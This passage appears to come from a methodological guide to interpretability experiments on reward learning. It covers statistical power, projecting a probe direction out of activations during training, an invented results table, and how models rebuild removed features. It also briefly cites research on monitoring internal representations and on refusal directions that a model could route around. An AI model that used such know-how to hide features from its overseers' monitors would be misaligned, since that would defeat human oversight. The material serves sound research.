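Three runs per arm are too few because the experiment involves several comparisons. If the researcher compares the reward arm with each of the other three and divides the usual 0.05 threshold among them, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.017. With four runs per arm, a rank-based test can reach this only if the two arms don't overlap at all. With five, the arms can overlap slightly, since the test still gives 4/252, or 0.016, when the lowest reward run falls below two of the reverse runs.

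If each run in the imitation arm copies the replies of one reward run, the two runs are paired, and a fair comparison swaps labels only within pairs. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03, which is above the stricter threshold. Six pairs give 1/64, just under it. The alternative is to train the imitators on replies from extra reward runs used for nothing else in the experiment. With five runs per arm, this takes 25 runs in total, which is feasible for a small model but expensive for a large one.

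### Removing the direction during training

One more run could test whether the model *needs* the feature in order to learn from the reward. At every layer and token, the researcher removes the component of the activations h along the probe's direction u, a vector of length 1:

h_new = h − (h · u) u

The model then can't use anything stored along u, either when it writes replies or when training updates its weights based on the rewards. The outcome to measure is the number of updates before, say, 80% of replies contain "for instance".

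A feature can affect what a model learns during training even if removing it from the finished model has no effect. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from its training data. Setting four related sparse autoencoder features to zero while the finished model generated text had no effect, and the behaviour still appeared 88% of the time. Fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced it to 0%, but also modestly reduced the model's coding ability.

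Slower learning would suggest that the direction, or something stored along it, helps with this kind of training, but it would not prove that the direction holds an estimate of reward. The chat model never receives its score as input, so the training algorithm still receives the reward when u is blocked. Blocking u can slow learning only by making the model worse at producing good replies to learn from, or by making the update less effective.

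Here are some invented results:

| Direction removed | Updates needed with reward | Updates needed with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 |
| Random direction | 104 | 62 |
| Formality, with similar variation in readings | 125 | 75 |
| Candidate feature | 160 | 96 |

Removing the candidate slows learning from reward by 60%, more than removing the random direction does. Removing the formality direction also slows learning, by 25%, so part of the slowdown comes from losing any direction that the model uses. Removing the candidate slows imitation by the same 60%. In this example, the direction helps the model learn to write the phrase, and there is no sign of a special role for reward. The evidence for such a role would be much stronger if imitation without the candidate had needed only 65 updates.

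Learning at normal speed would be just as easy to misread, because the model may rebuild the feature elsewhere. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses this in a simple linear model that has come to rely on an unwanted input. Once the researcher projects out the direction that carries the input, later layers have no access to that direction, and the model can recover the information only by carrying it along another one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this tendency on purpose. During training, it removes every refusal direction found so far, so that the model has to develop a new, independent one.

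The researcher should therefore fit a new probe to the blocked copy at intervals, using the same labelled conversations as the original, and check whether it gives the rewarded phrase a higher reading. If it does, the model has learned a replacement direction, which the researcher can add to the block before repeating the run. If several rounds reveal no replacement, and the model still learns the phrase as fast as it does with the matched direction removed, it probably didn't need a linear feature of this kind to do so.
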